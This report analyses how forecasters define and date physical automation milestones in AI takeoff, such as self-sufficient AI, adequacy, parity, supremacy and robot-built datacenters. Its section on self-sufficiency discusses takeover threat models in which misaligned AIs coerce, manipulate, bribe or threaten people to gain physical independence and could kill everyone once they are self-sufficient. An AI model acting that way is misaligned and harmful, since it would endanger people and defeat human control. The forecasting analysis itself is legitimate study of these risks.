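# Physical automation milestones in forecasts of AI takeoff

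## Takeoff forecasts and the physical side of AI

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond human level. Forecasters estimate when takeoff will begin, how long it will last and what will happen along the way. Most of the events they try to date are cognitive, such as AI writing all the code at an AI company or doing all of the company's research. Some also try to date physical events, such as the first datacenter that robots build and run without human help.

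Cognitive and physical milestones may be years apart, because AI systems depend on chips, buildings and electricity, which all still take human labour to produce. If AI could do all AI research tomorrow, construction crews and electricians would still have to build its next datacenter, using supplies from workers in mines and factories. Forecasts of physical milestones try to estimate how long AI would continue to depend on this labour.

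### What a takeoff forecast contains

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson treats takeoff speed as how quickly AI might improve as it approaches and passes human level. In his work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he measures it as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that AI is good enough at the tasks and that enough copies of it can run to replace everyone who does them. The measure excludes physical tasks, so a takeoff could be complete while people still do all the physical work, such as laying cables.

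The 20% and 100% points are milestones, conditions that are either met or not and to which a forecaster can attach a date. If a milestone is vague, its date is worthless. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described an example in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically "artificial general intelligence". Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit, but she thought the argument was not worth much effort while the term was so loose.

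Forecasters usually spread probability over many years rather than commit to one date. The median is the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of happening within five years, 50% within nine, and 75% within thirty, with a 10% chance that it never happens. The median is nine years, but that need not be the most likely year, and the milestone could well happen much sooner. Someone who thinks a milestone will probably never happen has no median date for it.

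Some median forecasts come from simulations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs its model many times with different values for uncertain inputs. The model's median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The group's forecasters then use their judgement to move that date earlier or later.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that its forecasts are conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government stepping in to slow AI down. Earlier editions left this unclear, and some forecasters made this assumption while their supplementary material implied the opposite. Anyone who reads the dates as unconditional predictions will expect the milestones too soon. The condition plausibly matters more for physical milestones than for cognitive ones, since a local authority can hold up a mine or a power plant for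 years by withholding a permit.

### The cognitive milestones and the intelligence explosion

Four cognitive milestones recur in takeoff forecasts. The first to arrive in most accounts is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful at that point.

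Full automation of AI research and development (AI R&D) means that AI can carry on AI research with little or no loss after the human researchers leave. Authors differ on how much loss they allow. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines the leading AI company firing its whole technical staff while chip factories stay fully staffed. She counts AI R&D as fully automated if technical progress then slows by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, reserves "full automation" for a process that AI systems drive entirely. It also defines "AI R&D" more widely than Cotra does, including the design and manufacture of improved hardware. Taken literally, full automation in this sense would require machines that make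 chips, although most of the paper's discussion concerns hypotheses, experiments and code.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all work a person can do remotely. OpenAI's definition, quoted by Cotra, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't specify whether manual work counts. Wikipedia's definition mentions only cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at practically every cognitive task.

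Cotra estimates that such differences in definition can easily double or triple the median timeline of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

Many forecasters single out full automation of AI R&D because it could close a feedback loop. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far beyond any human intellect could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, which yield better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research that engineers now do at firms such as the chip designer NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. In the chip production loop,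 AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining and transporting the materials and building and running the factories.

The feedback loops run at very different speeds. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. A new chip technology takes many months to go through factories and become a stock of finished chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

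Closing a loop does not guarantee an explosion. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the improvement, the next doubling has more than twice as much to draw on and arrives sooner. If it yields less, automation speeds up progress only temporarily. Toner and colleagues found no consensus at their workshop on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off.

Takeoff forecasts often leave out chip production. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the AI Futures Project's model omits the automation of hardware research and any unprecedented speed-up in chip production, and the forecasters correct for this by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, limited the time that each simulated run could take to get from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He drew the limit at random from two years, five years,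 ten years and no limit. This correction is a guess about how automated factories would affect takeoff and isn't based on a model of a factory.

### From quartz to a running model

The AI production stack is everything used to make and run AI systems: mines, materials, chip factories and their suppliers, power plants, datacenters, and the robots or people who work in them.

AI hardware depends on mining. Quartz supplies the silicon for chips, and copper carries current through power lines, transformers and the chips themselves. Heavy machines do most of the digging and hauling, while people plan the blasts, drive or supervise the trucks and repair what breaks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discuss this kind of work at length. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, argues that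 in many jobs a robot can do 99% of the work but a person has to be there for the last 1%, so a material mined in Chile still requires someone at the mine.

Furnaces then turn the quartz into crude silicon, chemical plants purify it, and other plants melt it, grow it into large crystals and saw the crystals into thin discs called wafers. Smelters and refineries similarly process copper. People monitor these processes, maintain the equipment and move much of the material between plants.

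Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, or fabs, and that the remaining people are there largely to fix the machines. Those people know things that no manual contains, such as which settings keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the fabs running again. Cotra replies that companies could profit from training AI on this unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could recover the rest by reading and by trial and error. Neither offers evidence from a fab, and Lee says that he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

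People do much of the work of fitting finished chips onto boards, boards into servers and servers into racks, and of connecting the cables. Crews pour the datacenter's foundations, put up the steel, and install transformers and cooling pipes. Once it is running, technicians replace failed parts, and other crews maintain the power plants and the grid. Lee's examples of work that still needs a human body include climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cable and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect it. Humanoid robots are not yet an alternative. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, most of them cannot do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing.

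Training and running the model is the one stage where people do nearly everything at a keyboard. Research scientists propose hypotheses and decide which experiments get computing time. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and gather data. AI has advanced furthest at this stage, and Toner and colleagues report that the leading companies already use their newest models to help build the next ones. The automated coder and full automation of AI R&D, in Cotra's sense, are both milestones for this last stage.

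Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, found it hard to separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy, because producing them involves so much logistics and many thousands of components. Cotra guesses that general-purpose robots would take on this long tail of tasks, so nobody would have to automate each one separately.

### What "AI runs production" can mean

The phrase "AI runs production" can mean that AI directs the work, that machines do the work, or that machines reproduce the means of doing it. This report distinguishes the three because they may arrive years apart. The forecasters cited so far do not make the distinction in these terms.

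AI directs the construction of a new datacenter if it picks the site, draws up the plans, orders the parts and tells each worker what to do, even if humans do all the physical work. Cotra asked Lee about people wearing cameras on their heads and earpieces through which AI gives them instructions. He agreed that AI could in theory run a whole society like that, if people put up with it.

Machines count as doing the work if robots and other equipment pour the concrete, mount the servers and later replace broken servers with nobody on site. This is true even if people in a factory made the robots and human engineers planned the whole job.

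Self-sufficient AI and an industrial explosion both depend on machines that can do the work and also make their own successors, meaning the robots, excavators, lithography machines and chips, and the factories that produce them. Self-sufficient AI could maintain itself and keep increasing its numbers if every human died. In an industrial explosion, production keeps speeding up because machines make more and better machines.

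Machines can take over direction and physical work in either order. In a fab, machines carry out routine steps under human direction. On a building site, AI could direct human crews long before robots could replace them. Reproduction is harder to reach than either, because it remains incomplete if even one job in the chain can only be done by people.

Each also needs different things. To direct work, AI needs good judgement, some cameras and willing workers. To do the work, it needs sturdy machines wherever the work is, and to reproduce, it also needs the entire chain of factories. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that even AI with all the necessary skills would not be enough if people still ran the power plants and nobody had installed the robots to replace them. But she expects the physical side to follow quickly once AI has taken over its own research. She argues there that such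 AI would probably learn physical skills from very little data, and that the main remaining task would be to deploy it and manufacture enough actuators, the arms, vehicles and other devices through which AI can act on the physical world.

Lee expects a long delay, and his estimates show how much the definition matters. By Cotra's account, he had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty. The figures are not directly comparable, because "would not be surprised" is weaker than a median. Still, he would probably give a much earlier date if asked only about cognitive work than if asked about mines and power plants too, even though his beliefs about the technology would be the same. The dates would differ because of robot hardware. Lee thinks that today's humanoids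 fall well short of human hands, and that even a good prototype would have to become cheap, durable and easy to repair before it could replace many people.

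## Self-sufficient AI and degrees of automation

Lee's and Cotra's dates for self-sufficient AI are decades apart, and the disagreement is clear because Cotra defined the term fairly precisely. Cotra (2026) proposed it in *Self-sufficient AI* in January of that year as a more concrete thing to forecast than AGI. The term covers a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure: chips, the industries that produce and power the chips, and robots that can build and maintain those industries. The AIs are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

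In a footnote to the post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that "indefinitely" means growth until the AIs approach hard physical limits. She expects this to involve colonising space, but a reader who thinks that impossible can instead take the limit to be the largest AI population the Earth could support.

### Maintenance, copying and growth

To be self-sufficient, AIs would have to keep their own hardware running. Electrical transformers burn out, roofs leak and chips fail, so on hardware like today's, AIs would need large numbers of robots to repair and eventually replace their power supply and datacenters. An AI population that did only this would stay the same size.

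The AIs would also have to make more copies of themselves. At first they might do this without new hardware, by distilling themselves (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or by making their code more efficient. If a datacenter runs a million copies and better software halves the computing each one needs, it can run two million. Cotra expects such improvements to run out at some point. After that, more copies would require more chips, and the AIs would have to carry out every step of production, from mining quartz to building the datacenter.

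Finally, the AIs would have to keep growing past each shortage. Over many doublings, they would exhaust mines and outgrow power sources, and would repeatedly have to find new ones. Cotra adds that they would probably have to adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids. She thinks all this would take science well beyond what humans know. By the end, the AIs might run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

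The demand for continued growth is in tension with Cotra's stated aim of a minimal threshold. She leaves the intelligence explosion out of the definition to keep the threshold minimal, even though she expects self-sufficient AIs to cause one. Yet the definition still requires technology that nobody has. The tension mostly goes away if "could" refers to what the AIs are able to do when the people die. They would not need to have a substitute for high-purity quartz already, as long as they were capable of finding one before the quartz ran out.

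But this reading makes the milestone harder to check. Two AI populations could have identical robots and factories and differ only in whether they would solve a materials problem forty years later. Anyone judging whether AI was self-sufficient in a given year would have to guess whether it would solve such problems.

Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. Misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with human goals, would destroy themselves too if they killed everyone before they were self-sufficient. The milestone is therefore some guide to when AIs could kill everyone and survive, but a much weaker guide to when people could lose control of AI. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks, and that they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what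 they need. She considered forecasting when AIs could take over if they worked together, but found it too unclear what would count as a takeover.

### Buterin's definition of AGI

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a similar test on X. According to the English versions of his post in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* and on Coinlive, AGI is AI powerful enough to continue civilisation independently if it were loaded into a robot body and all humans suddenly disappeared. Buterin conceded that this is very difficult to measure, but he thought it captured what people feel separates AGI from the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly relies on human input.

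Both tests concern what AI could do if every human were gone. The main difference is that Buterin gives the AI a robot body, so his test covers only the AI's abilities, while Cotra's AIs have to manage with whatever robots exist when the people die. If an AI could run a power plant but no power plant had robots for it to operate, it might pass Buterin's test and fail Cotra's.

They also differ over what has to survive. "Civilisation" could mean a fixed number of AIs that keep the power on and continue doing science, while Cotra requires their number to grow. Buterin's wording mentions a single body, though he presumably meant robots in general. Read literally, his test would be strangely hard, because one robot would have to keep the world's power grids running while it built the second.

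Buterin separately defines superintelligence as the point at which keeping people involved no longer adds to productivity. He compares this to board games, where he says AI reached that point only in the past decade. Cotra later used almost the same idea, and the same comparison, for her highest degree of automation.

### Why deployment counts

Cotra calls the milestone's dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, fabs and fab equipment makers to race to automate as soon as AI can handle every part of its own production, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would then delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

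She gives several reasons. The industry doesn't sell mainly to consumers under heavy regulation, and its culture favours new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier was slow, AI companies could buy it or do its work themselves. And if the necessary abilities are still several years away, earlier AI systems will have spread through the industry by then, so companies could add the new systems to existing workflows.

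The objection is that a single date then mixes a technical forecast with a forecast of business and policy. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to have all the necessary skills in 2030 and companies to take ten years to deploy it. Another expects the skills in 2038 and deployment within two years. Both would give 2040 for self-sufficient AI, though they disagree about both the technology and its deployment. A highly skilled robot in 2031 would surprise only the second forecaster. A law against unstaffed power plants, passed in 2032 and repealed in 2037, might change only the first forecaster's date.

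In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. He estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and notes that AI has so far spread faster than they did in nearly every way.

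Alexander's gap doesn't contradict Cotra's gap of a couple of years, because his covers office work across the whole economy and hers covers the AI industry. But her milestone covers more than that industry. Her reasons fit an AI company or a chip designer well, though they fit a copper mine or an electricity utility less well, because both need permits and also serve customers outside the AI industry. An AI company that bought a mine would still have to wait for the permits.

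Skill and deployment are hard to separate. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises an argument by Narayanan, a computer scientist, that systems such as self-driving cars have to operate in real conditions before they run into the failures they can learn from. Developers must wait for this data, and people may not want to be test subjects. If he is right, AI will learn some of the skills for running a fab only by working in fabs, so deployment will begin before the skills are complete. That supports Cotra's decision to treat the two together, but it also suggests she is too optimistic about the delay. A forecaster can meet most of the objection by giving a date for self-sufficiency and stating how much of the wait is for skills and how much is for deployment.

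### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) added degrees of automation, measured by how much productivity a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped working. Cotra writes that in every major sector, the loss would always have been 100%. Farmers have far better machines than they had a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve.

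Adequacy is the first point at which removing the people would reduce productivity by less than 100%, because machines alone can produce something. Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people would. People may still be much better at many important tasks at that point. Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise productivity. Cotra's example is chess, where a person who defers to the computer on every move can still draw, but only adds cost for anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar.

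The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people.

The table below uses invented figures for a copper mine to show how the degrees of automation differ. Output is in truckloads a day on a fixed budget. "People alone" means people with the drills and trucks they use now, but no AI. "Machines alone" means AI and all the equipment, with no people.

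| Stage | People plus machines | Machines alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 9% |
| Adequacy | 150 | 3 | 100 | 98% | 33% |
| Parity | 300 | 105 | 100 | 65% | 67% |
| Less than 25% loss | 500 | 380 | 100 | 24% | 80% |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,020 | 100 | 2% gain | 90% |

The two losses add up to 131% at adequacy and 132% at parity. If *T* is the output of people and machines together, *M* that of machines alone and *P* that of people alone, the losses are (*T* − *M*)/*T* and (*T* − *P*)/*T*, which add up to 2 − (*M* + *P*)/*T*. This equals 100% only if *M* + *P* = *T*, as it would if people and machines worked separate pits and neither helped the other. The sum is larger when they help each other. It is smaller at supremacy, 88% here, because the people have started to get in the way.

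The formula also gives a simpler test for parity, which is whether machines alone would produce more than people alone. In the example, the machines must produce more than people could get from the mine without AI, which is a high bar. The bar can fall even if the machines don't improve. If the miners forget how to work without AI, or if the company buys drills that only AI can operate, people alone might produce two truckloads a day. The mine in the "adequacy" row would then be at parity as well.

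Parity is measured by removing only the AIs and leaving the ordinary machines in place. Nobody can make a modern chip by hand, so a fab without any machines would produce nothing. If parity were measured by removing all the machines, a fab would reach it with the first chip it produced without people.

The AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone is a parity test for one occupation, except that it depends on whether a company would rather give up its software engineers or its AI. Laying off engineers also saves their salaries, so a company might prefer to do it while they still contributed somewhat more than the AI. Cotra's threshold for full automation of AI R&D, a slowdown of less than 25%, is stricter than parity, as the fourth row of the table illustrates.

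The three milestones could apply to any sector. Cotra applies them to AI research and to AI production, meaning the work of the whole AI production stack, for a total of six milestones. She chose these two sectors because she expects them to set the pace for the rest.

Supremacy in AI production is an extreme condition because it takes a wide range of physical and scientific skills. Cotra therefore argues in Planned Obsolescence that once AIs reach it, people would be worse than useless for practically any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as mining ore or sending something into space. This is plausible if the AIs run an industry as varied as today's, but less convincing if they reach supremacy by simplifying the industry, for example with a few standard designs for factories and power plants, because they would then have mastered fewer skills.

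She describes supremacy in production as well past barely self-sufficient AI, but doesn't say where self-sufficiency falls between adequacy and supremacy. It has no fixed place on that scale, because the scale compares machines with people. Self-sufficiency depends instead on whether machines make enough to replace what wears out.

### Hard cases

Suppose that robots can replace every part that fails in the world's datacenters and power plants, but that nothing can make new parts without people. There are 100,000 servers, 10,000 fail each year, and a warehouse holds 100,000 spares. If everyone died, the AIs could run at full strength for ten years, and better software might let their number grow during that time. They would not be self-sufficient unless they could use the ten years to work out how to make servers, but an observer who checked after three years could easily think that they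 were. They would have reached adequacy if output means running AI systems, at least until the warehouse is empty, but not if it means new hardware. Cotra's definition of AI production includes both, so a forecaster would have to pick one.

Suppose that machines can make everything in the stack, but each year 10% of the equipment wears out and the machines replace only 6%. This stack is adequate, because machines alone produce output, but it is not self-sufficient. This conclusion is inferred from Cotra's two definitions, as she does not discuss the case.

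If the machines replace 6% of the remaining equipment each year, the stack shrinks by 4% a year. Half of it is gone after about 17 years and 87% after 50. If they instead replace a fixed amount each year, equal to 6% of the original equipment, the stack shrinks towards 60% of its original size, where the 10% that wears out each year equals the amount replaced. This second stack might last a very long time, but it would fail Cotra's definition because it could not grow.

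The number of AI copies can keep growing while the stock of chips declines. If better software lets each chip run 30% more copies every year and the stock of chips falls by 4% a year, the number of copies grows by about 25% a year. It starts to shrink only when the software improvements run out. Judging whether AI is self-sufficient therefore requires looking at the equipment as well as the number of copies.

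Even parity doesn't guarantee that AI is self-sufficient. People and AI working together could build a stack so large that machines alone could not replace what wears out each year, even though they produced more than people alone. AI could also become self-sufficient before parity, with machines slowly sustaining and expanding a small stack of their own while people still contributed far more to total production. If production is already growing with people involved, supremacy does imply self-sufficiency, because production would grow even faster without them.

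Suppose a stack needs one human specialist, the only person who can realign a certain lithography machine, which prints the circuits onto chips. If she stopped working, chip production would soon fall to zero. With chips as the measure of output, this stack has not even reached adequacy, and it scores the same as one that needs ten million people. That seems wrong for most purposes, particularly for takeover, since AIs that depended on one person could try to bribe or threaten her. Counting the people AI still needs would show the difference, and Cotra has also suggested milestones of that kind.

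Whether the specialist is indispensable also depends on how long the AIs have to learn her job. They could do without her if they could learn to realign the machine by trial and error before the existing chips wore out. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and it is unclear how replaceable the few remaining people are.

The last case is AI that has every skill but no robots. It passes Buterin's test, which assumes the AI has a body, but fails Cotra's if the power goes off before the AIs can build anything. Better skills would not solve this quickly. Epoch AI point out that robot production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight. However, the AIs would rarely start with no robots at all, since factories already contain robot arms, and drones and self-driving vehicles exist. Cotra allows that the AIs might find a creative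 solution. With a few thousand usable machines and a year's supply of fuel, they might be able to build enough robots in time, in which case they would have been self-sufficient from the start. Self-sufficiency therefore requires enough deployed robots for the AIs to build the rest without human help, which could be far fewer than one at every workplace.

### Where the AI stack ends

Collier told Cotra and Lee that she found it hard to separate the AI stack from the rest of the economy, partly because of incentives. She could see why a company would train AI on a very specific step in chipmaking, but saw less reason for anyone to do the same for every component further upstream. A factory that makes bearings for mining trucks, for instance, is in some sense part of AI production, but its managers may never think about AI.

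To support her guess that general-purpose robots would do this work, Cotra compared physical tasks with cognitive ones. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods specific to each. Coding, conversation, essay writing and answering questions about history then came "all in a mush", because developers trained models on a very broad range of text. She thinks physical work has started down the same path. People mechanised some tasks centuries ago with single-purpose machines. Self-driving cars are more general, but they still only drive. Any AI that could handle mining, construction, maintenance and unexpected new tasks would need even more general robots. On this view, a robot that can do most factory work can also work in the bearing factory.

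Lee expects companies to save money by using specialised robots, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, and having a person do the last few percent of the job. In that case the bearing factory might keep a few workers for decades, because nobody would earn much by replacing them. Cotra's reply holds only if general-purpose robots become cheap enough to replace this combination even in small factories. The comparison with language models doesn't show that they will, because a robot, unlike a model, can't be copied for almost nothing.

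General-purpose robots would explain how the outlying tasks get automated, but Collier had also asked where the stack stops. Cotra's two schemes differ here. Self-sufficiency needs no boundary because it hypothetically removes every person in the world. If the AIs need truck bearings and can't get them, they will fail, whether or not anyone had listed bearings as part of the stack. Adequacy, parity and supremacy remove people from only one sector, so someone has to decide who counts as part of it. If the sector includes only fabs, datacenters and power plants, machines could reach adequacy while human miners and bearing makers kept them supplied. If it also includes all suppliers, and their suppliers, the same machines might not have reached adequacy.

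A workable rule is to count an activity as part of the stack if AIs on their own would eventually stop growing without it. This includes truck bearings, lubricants and ports. It excludes much of what the industry needs today, such as canteens, staff housing and the farms that feed the workers, because these exist only to support people. The resulting stack includes more than the famous chip companies but is much smaller than the whole economy.

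The rule still leaves some guesswork, because AIs on their own could choose different technology. They might accept slower chips that need fewer rare materials, or run smaller factories that use fewer kinds of parts. Cotra thinks it plausible that self-sufficiency will come first through some biologically inspired technology, which would bypass much of today's supply chain. Counting the components in that supply chain may therefore overstate what AIs would have to reproduce. But AIs could not skip it entirely, because today's laboratories and factories would first have to produce whatever replaces it.

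### Could anyone tell?

Cotra says it will be hard to tell when AI research first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could only just manage it. In April 2026 she thought AIs had not reached it yet. She expected that if AI agents had to replace all the human researchers, they would probably get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might advance the field a little over years.

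The same problem applies to production. A fab that could make 2% of its normal output without people would lose almost all its revenue by doing so, so nobody would try. Short trials are affordable but can mislead. Running a fab unattended for a weekend would show only that nothing important broke in that time. The fab would still be using materials and spare parts that people had delivered beforehand, and it could be wearing out faster than machines could rebuild it.

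Parity is harder to measure in one respect, because it compares a sector without people to the same sector without AI, and nobody wants to create either situation. Strikes and AI outages give a rough idea of the losses, but both can mislead. A fab can ship chips from stock for the first days of a strike, which makes the loss of people look too small. People who have just lost their AI tools may do much worse than they would after a month of practice, so a short outage can make the loss of AI look too large.

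Supremacy should be the easiest milestone to notice. If people lowered productivity, a company that removed them would undercut its competitors, and others would copy it. But where the law requires a person on site, people may keep their jobs after supremacy, and employment figures would then make it look as if supremacy had not been reached.

Secrecy also makes the automation of AI research hard to track. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, argues that it probably won't happen in one recognisable event and will take place almost entirely out of public view. Mines, power plants and construction sites are harder to hide, and an outsider can often find out how many people work at one and roughly what it produces, though not what would happen if those workers left.

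Cotra would like someone to map the whole stack, work out what people and robots each do in it, and track how this changes. She suggests starting with questions such as how automated TSMC's fabs are today. Such a map could rule out adequacy for as long as it contained an essential task that no machine had ever done, but it would not give the date of adequacy. It also could not establish that machines had reached adequacy, because some of the work people do appears in no job description and is noticed only when nobody does it. Finding that work requires a trial without people. A datacenter is probably one of the cheaper places to hold one, since the operator could keep staff out of a single building for several months and count the faults the robots failed to fix.

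## Robots that build and operate datacenters

Running one datacenter for several months without staff would test whether robots can maintain it. A more ambitious milestone would require robots to build the datacenter as well. This second milestone is much less demanding than self-sufficient AI and is easy to picture, so it is a good test case for how much we can learn about AI running production from a physical milestone.

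In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the closest published description of this milestone. He wrote that robots that can build other robots, "and in some sense, datacenters that can build other ...", were not far off. He imagined people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", after which the robots would dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip factories and datacenters. He suggested that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, but gave no date for the rest. According to Dayanand's *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*, Altman said much the same at a conference in Dubai later that year.

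Altman's remark is loosely about reproduction, since his robots would have to run an entire supply chain. Robots that assemble a datacenter from delivered parts would do far less. Altman has also set OpenAI the goal of a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. In a passage that TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge* quotes, he says this will take years and need innovation in robotics, among other things. But the goal is a rate of output, which OpenAI could in principle reach with enough human crews.

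No forecaster appears to have published a date for the narrower milestone, in which robots build and operate a datacenter but people may still make the parts. A forecaster would first have to decide which work counts and how much of it people may still do.

### The work and the workers

Builders of a large datacenter first clear and level the ground and dig foundations and trenches. They then put up the shell (the floor slab, frame, walls and roof). Electricians install transformers, backup generators and switchgear, the heavy switches that route power and cut it off. Pipefitters install the pumps, pipes and chillers that carry away heat. Crews bring in the racks of servers, fix them in place and connect thousands of cables. In the last stage, commissioning, engineers run every system under load and cut the power on purpose to check that the backups start. The permanent staff then watch for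 faults, swap failed parts and repair whatever they can't swap.

Building a datacenter employs far more people than running it. *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*, from the Australian Computer Society, reports that Hyperion, Meta's US$50 billion datacenter in Louisiana, is expected to create 7,500 jobs during construction and 1,000 permanent ones. It also cites an analysis by the firm DCGeeks, which found one permanent job for every US$33 million invested in a large, efficient AI datacenter. At that ratio, Hyperion would have about 1,500 permanent jobs, and a planned site in Queensland would have about 700, half the 1,400 its backers promise. Staffing forecasts can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, and people promoting a site have a reason to give high estimates.

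If 7,500 people worked at Hyperion for three years, they would put in 22,500 worker-years, more than the permanent staff would in 22 years. At $150,000 per worker-year, that would cost about $3.4 billion, or 7% of the price of the site. The three years and the $150,000 are assumptions, but the share would stay small even if they were moderately wrong. Most of the site's price presumably covers chips, electrical equipment and materials made elsewhere.

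So wages alone give companies only a modest reason to use robots on site. Avoiding delay is a better reason, because chips earn nothing until they are installed. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) says the largest cloud companies need new capacity faster than conventional construction crews can reliably deliver it. Such a company might pay more for robots than for a crew if the robots finished the building earlier.

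### Machines on the building site

Robots are much better at getting around than at handling things. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that companies already use autonomous robots to deliver food, move goods through warehouses and inspect infrastructure in remote places. Most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remain in the laboratory. The robots working on datacenters mostly fit this pattern.

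For site preparation, Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, says that small machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success, but that this was beginning to change by August 2026. That summer, larger machines from the firm Built Robotics were helping to build the solar power for Hyperion, according to Ticong (2026) in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Meta✴ отправила в болота Луизианы 65-тонных роботов на постройку солнечной электростанции* (2026), reports that there are ten machines, which together install almost 1,000 piles a day, or about 100 each.

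The pile driving is part of a real project, so it is stronger evidence than a demonstration. But it is a single task repeated thousands of times on open ground, and it is for a solar farm rather than the datacenter itself. People still have to mount and wire the panels.

Inside the building, the clearest case of robotic construction is drilling the floor slab. A large datacenter needs thousands of precisely placed holes for the stops that hold server racks in position and the supports for overhead pipes and cables. Data Center Frontier describes a pilot in which robots from the tool maker DEWALT and its partner August Robotics drilled more than 90,000 holes for a leading cloud company. The manufacturers report that 99.97% of the holes were accurate in location and depth, and that the robots worked up to ten times as fast as traditional methods and saved about 80 weeks across ten projects.

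Even on these figures, about 27 holes were wrong, and someone has to find and redo them before installing a rack on top. The saving is a useful eight weeks per project, but human crews still do the work in the rest of the schedule.

Robots that put up walls and frames are at an earlier stage. All3, a startup in London, plans to use four-legged robots to assemble factory-made components on a housing project in Koblenz in early 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *AI is moving onto the construction site*, which the cloud company Nebius supplied. People will still do some of the work. All3's founder, Rodion Shishkov, says every urban plot is different, so his company designs each building around what its robots can do. Datacenters vary less than city housing, so the method might suit them better.

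The evidence is weakest for robots doing power and cooling work. Data Center Frontier lists layout, anchoring and inspection as the next jobs for construction robots after drilling, but mentions no robot that wires switchgear or joins cooling pipes. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, expects demand for electricians, plumbers and carpenters to rise over the next decade. Huang wants the public to welcome new datacenters, so he has a reason to stress the jobs they bring. Even so, his forecast is hard to reconcile with robots taking over these trades within a few years.

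### Machines in the data hall

Once a datacenter is built, robots can help move the racks in. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that Meta demonstrated a self-driving robot for moving heavy server racks in 2023 and has since deployed some of its earlier robots in Iowa and Virginia.

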